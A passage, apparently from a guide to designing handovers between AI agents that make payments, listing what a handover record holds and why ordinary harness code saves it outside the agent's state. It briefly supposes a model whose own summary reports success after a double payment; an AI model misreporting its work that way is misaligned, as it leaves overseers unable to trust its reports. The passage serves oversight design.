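| Service limits | Keys last 24 hours, searches lag by two minutes | To know when a resend is safe and when an empty search means something |
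| Budget held | Up to $30 | To avoid spending the same money again |
| Instructions and approvals | Instruction version 1, approval already used | To notice changes and avoid reusing an approval |
| Way to reverse it, and a contact | Refund through the service, accounts team | To compensate or escalate |

A can't write this record at the handover because it may be suspended or terminated by then. As with the deployment log described earlier, the harness has to save each entry before it sends the request. At worst, B then wastes time checking a payment that was never sent.

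Ordinary code should write the record, since a model's own summary may show success after a double payment. The record should be stored outside the agent's saved state. Otherwise, restoring A to an earlier checkpoint would erase the entries for everything A had done since. B's actions should go in the same record as A's, because the supervisor may have to replace B before anyone learns what happened to A's payment.
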